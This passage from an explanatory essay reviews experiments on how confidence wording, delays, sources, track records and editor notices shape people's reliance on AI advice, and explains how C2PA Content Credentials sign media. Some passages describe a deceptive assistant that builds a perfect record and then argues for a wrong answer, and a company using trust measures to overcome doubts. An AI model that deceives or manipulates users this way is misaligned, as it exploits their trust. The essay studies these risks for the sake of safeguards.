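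Wording can have a much larger effect than this. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4 per cent of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52 per cent of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96 per cent of those that began "I am certain it's". Responding to wording in this way is useful only if the assistant's stated confidence matches its accuracy, and Kim and colleagues cite evidence that language models' expressions of confidence match their accuracy poorly.

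Separate confidence ratings have done less. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 people one chatbot exchange each, about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The chatbot's answer was either right or wrong, and most versions included a confidence rating, a list of sources or both. People scored answers labelled high-confidence 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy and those labelled low-confidence 3.62. The effect of the label did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. Whether the answer was correct affected people's scores no more than the label did, although one of the wrong answers gave a starting dose five times too high.

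Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users and found that they disagreed about what "confidence" meant. Some thought a percentage was the chance that the answer was right, while others thought it was the share of the answer that was right. One assumed that high confidence meant the AI had already checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found a similar danger in more detailed displays. Showing uncertainty word by word made people agree with the AI more often. Showing it for each relationship the answer described made people click fewer links and search the web less, so they seem to have relied on the display in place of some of the checking it was meant to encourage.

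"I'm not sure" is a human-like cue, since it uses "I" and admits to doubt. It worked better than the impersonal version without making the search engine seem more human, so banning every human-like cue could remove a useful one. Removing forced warmth looks more promising. In the quiz by Yazan and colleagues, people accepted fewer wrong answers from the neutral chatbot than from the warm one, and at least as many right ones. Removing a name or a face would help less, because adding them has had little effect on whether people take advice.

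### Making people think first

Another approach is to delay the advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 people to make pictured meals healthier by replacing the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI correctly identified that ingredient three times in four. Two ordinary designs showed its suggestion and reasons immediately. Three others made people answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing the suggestion.

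When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64 per cent of the time with the ordinary designs and 48 per cent with the slower ones. Across all questions, however, the two groups picked the right ingredient about equally often (56 and 57 per cent). The averages imply that the slower designs reduced success when the AI was right, from roughly 72 to 67 per cent. People with no AI still did best on the questions the AI got wrong. They picked the right ingredient 49 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for people using the slower designs.

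Users also found the slower designs more complicated. People who did better when the AI was wrong tended to trust the system less and to be less keen to use it. On the harder task of choosing both the ingredient to remove and the best replacement, only people who enjoy demanding thinking gained significantly. When the AI was wrong, their success rose from 2 to 11 per cent, while other people's rose from 3 to 6 per cent.

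In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) had all 400 participants answer questions before seeing advice from GPT-4o, and tested whether adding a second measure helped. Participants answered two law-school entrance questions and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They could change their answers after seeing the advice, which was randomly good or bad. One group's advice ended with a reminder to verify it. Another group saw the model's uncertain words highlighted in red or pink. A third saw the reasoning without the final answer.

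The table shows how often people accepted right and wrong answers in the three experiments, with and without each measure. The figures for Bo and colleagues come from the law-school questions and count only cases where a person's first answer differed from the advice.

| Measure | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, but" | 92% → 89% | 56% → 48% | Kim and colleagues |
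| "It's not clear, but" | 95% → 83% | 67% → 52% | Kim and colleagues |
| Answering first, waiting or clicking | about 72% → 67% | 64% → 48% | Buçinca and colleagues |
| Reminder to verify | 66% → 71% | 56% → 44% | Bo and colleagues |
| Highlighted words | 66% → 52% | 56% → 38% | Bo and colleagues |
| Final answer left out | 66% → 58% | 56% → 37% | Bo and colleagues |

Only the reminder, the simplest measure, meets the standard. It was the same for good and bad advice, so if it helped, it must have done so by making people examine the reasoning. But Bo and colleagues ran twelve tests of whether a measure improved the balance between good and bad reliance, and this was the only significant result, so it could easily be due to chance. The reminder had no clear benefit for the jars, and Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore it.

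Leaving out the final answer worked less well with the jars, where people had to finish a calculation to learn what the AI recommended. The share who moved towards bad advice fell from 85 to 57 per cent, but the share who moved towards good advice fell almost as much, from 91 to 67 per cent. People also took much longer with this version. Highlighting words made the advice seem less accurate and less helpful, and people were less confident after using it.

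Participants could not rely on their own confidence to judge whether to follow the AI. On the law-school questions, their confidence rose more after they made the wrong choice than after they made the right one.

### Sources, explanations and track records

A source lets people check a particular claim, which a general warning cannot do. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) compared sources with explanations. According to the summary in *PaperTrail* (2026), explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources that people could check reduced reliance on wrong answers and supported reliance on right ones. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reports that contradictions within a wrong explanation also made people more wary.

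So sources come closest to meeting the standard, but people have to use them. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants said they had relied on the linked sources for about two-thirds of the replies, but opened a link for only about a third. One participant trusted a reply if a link's title seemed to agree with it. A source can also repeat the error. People in the quiz by Yazan and colleagues searched the web and found the same wrong answers there.

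An assistant could instead argue against its own answers when a user seems too trusting. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested this with Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta. Users with low trust saw reasons to accept the model's answer, and users with high trust saw reasons to doubt it. Under-reliance fell from 65.1 to 44.4 per cent in the low-trust group, and over-reliance fell from 56.4 to 42.4 per cent in the high-trust group. These are large improvements, but they don't show whether the high-trust users also rejected more right answers. The method also requires measuring how much each user trusts the assistant, and a dishonest company could use that information to overcome people's doubts.

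A track record could help people decide how much to trust a source before it says anything. In one of the experiments by Jones and colleagues, described earlier, people took an assistant's record into account only if they saw the correct answer after each round. But in the last round, the assistant always argued for a wrong answer against a right one that the participant had been very sure of, and an assistant with a perfect record until then misled people more often if they had seen the correct answers.

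Feedback therefore helped people choose between a good and a bad assistant, but it left them more exposed to the good one's first mistake. Trusting a source with a perfect record is reasonable, and over many questions it should improve people's answers. It also gives a dishonest source a reason to tell the truth until lying would benefit it more. Participants were poor at recognising this risk. In another of the experiments, they noticed that a consistently wrong assistant made many errors, but thought it about as likely to be making honest mistakes as to have been instructed to mislead them.

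Publishing a record is easier than giving feedback after every claim. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), which studied lie detection, researchers told some participants how accurate the AI had been, for example that it had picked the right person in one of five sets. Five cases are too few to judge by, because a source that is right 60 per cent of the time would still get one or none right about 9 per cent of the time. A useful record needs many more cases, on the same kind of subject, chosen by somebody other than the source.

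### What carries over to a broadcast

In all these experiments, people read advice from an assistant or another source on a screen and could take their time over it. Some of the remedies would be harder to use in one-way video. Viewers seldom have an answer of their own before they hear the presenter's, and few will stop a one-minute clip to open a source. A presenter could easily say "police have not confirmed this", but viewers might forget the warning and remember the claim. Track records should transfer best to video, because they describe the source rather than the conversation.

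Newsrooms can also mark individual claims as false or unverified. The "false" label that Altay and Gilardi put on headlines met the standard, but checking takes time, and a viral video may reach most of its audience before anyone checks it.

The label "unverified" is quicker to apply but less precise. In the example of the presenter with 70 true claims and 30 false ones, suppose checkers confirm 50 of the true claims in time and mark the other 50 claims unverified. Viewers who believed only the confirmed claims would judge 80 of the 100 claims correctly, compared with 70 if they believed everything. They would accept no false claims but miss 20 true ones, which in breaking news might include the most urgent.

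A notice could also name an editor who answers for the script and say where to report mistakes. In *Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?*, Prajod (2026) argues that such notices reflect what journalists consider responsible and may not suit readers. The evidence is the small Dutch experiment described earlier, in which detailed notices lowered trust in some articles. The experiment didn't compare accurate articles with inaccurate ones, so it can't show whether the lost trust was deserved.

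Readers' trust may be the wrong measure of whether naming an editor helps, because the notice could make the programme more accurate even if nobody reads it. An editor whose name is on the script has a reason to catch errors before the broadcast. A channel that follows up reports of errors can also correct them. Neither benefit would appear in an experiment that changes only the notice. But the name has to belong to a real person whom viewers can hold responsible, and anyone able to invent a newsreader could make up the editor too.

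Prajod's participants suggested giving the details only to people who want them, for instance behind an information button. Other ideas included a page explaining how the outlet uses AI, a bar showing AI's share of the work, and a label for articles made without AI. Kusters and colleagues tested something similar, a simple chatbot that answered readers' questions about how an article was made and gave the most detailed information of their four designs. An information button would spare people a long notice, but the viewers who most need the details may be the least likely to press it. Prajod also warns that outlets could publish notices that nobody reads in order to look open.

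### Signed credentials

A digital signature is harder to fake than a label or an editor's name. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard for attaching digitally signed records to pictures, sound and video. People usually see these records under the name Content Credentials.

To attach a signed record of a file's history, a camera, editing program or AI generator first saves facts about the file, such as which tool made it, when, and what edits followed. The software then calculates a "hash", a short string of characters that changes if anybody alters the content. It puts the hash and the facts into a record and signs the record with the publisher's or toolmaker's secret key. A certificate from a recognised authority links that key to its owner. If somebody later edits the file with compatible software, the program adds a new signed record that refers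 to the old one.

To check a credential, a viewer's app or a platform recalculates the hash and compares it with the one in the record. It uses the certificate to confirm the signature is genuine, and checks that the certificate comes from an authority on its trusted list. If these checks pass, it can show who signed the file and what they recorded about its history. If somebody has changed the picture or sound without signing the change, the check fails.

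A valid credential shows where a file came from and that nobody has secretly altered it since, but not that its content is true. Mirage could have signed the segment that misnamed the shepherd, and the credential would still have been valid. The facts in the record are also only as reliable as whoever signed them.

Origin can still be a good guide to truth if viewers know something about the publisher. In the earlier example of 100 synthetic news videos, 57 of the 60 from broadcasters were right, but only 8 of the 40 from anonymous accounts were. If the broadcasters signed their videos, viewers who believed only those would judge 89 of the 100 correctly, compared with 65 for viewers who believed everything.

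That result depends on the credentials staying attached. A credential can disappear when a platform processes a video or when somebody films a screen. Suppose 20 of the broadcasters' videos, 19 of them accurate, lost their credentials. Viewers who believed only signed videos would then make only 71 correct judgements, because they would reject 27 true reports. A missing credential is therefore weak evidence against a video until most honest publishers sign their work and most platforms preserve the signatures. Kusters and colleagues describe such technical methods as still unreliable, and add that even a perfect one would not settle how to present the information to audiences. LinkedIn already uses Content Credentials, but other large platforms have their own labels with different wording.

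Unlike most other remedies, credentials don't depend on the cooperation of liars. The operator of a deceptive account has no reason to express doubt, link to sources that contradict the script or publish an honest record of errors. But the operator can't produce a real broadcaster's signature without its key, so a copied newsreader would lack that signature. Its absence protects viewers only if they or the platform expect to find it. Credentials do much less against the women in the TikTok videos about Singapore, who didn't claim to work for a known broadcaster, so viewers had no broadcaster's signature to look for.
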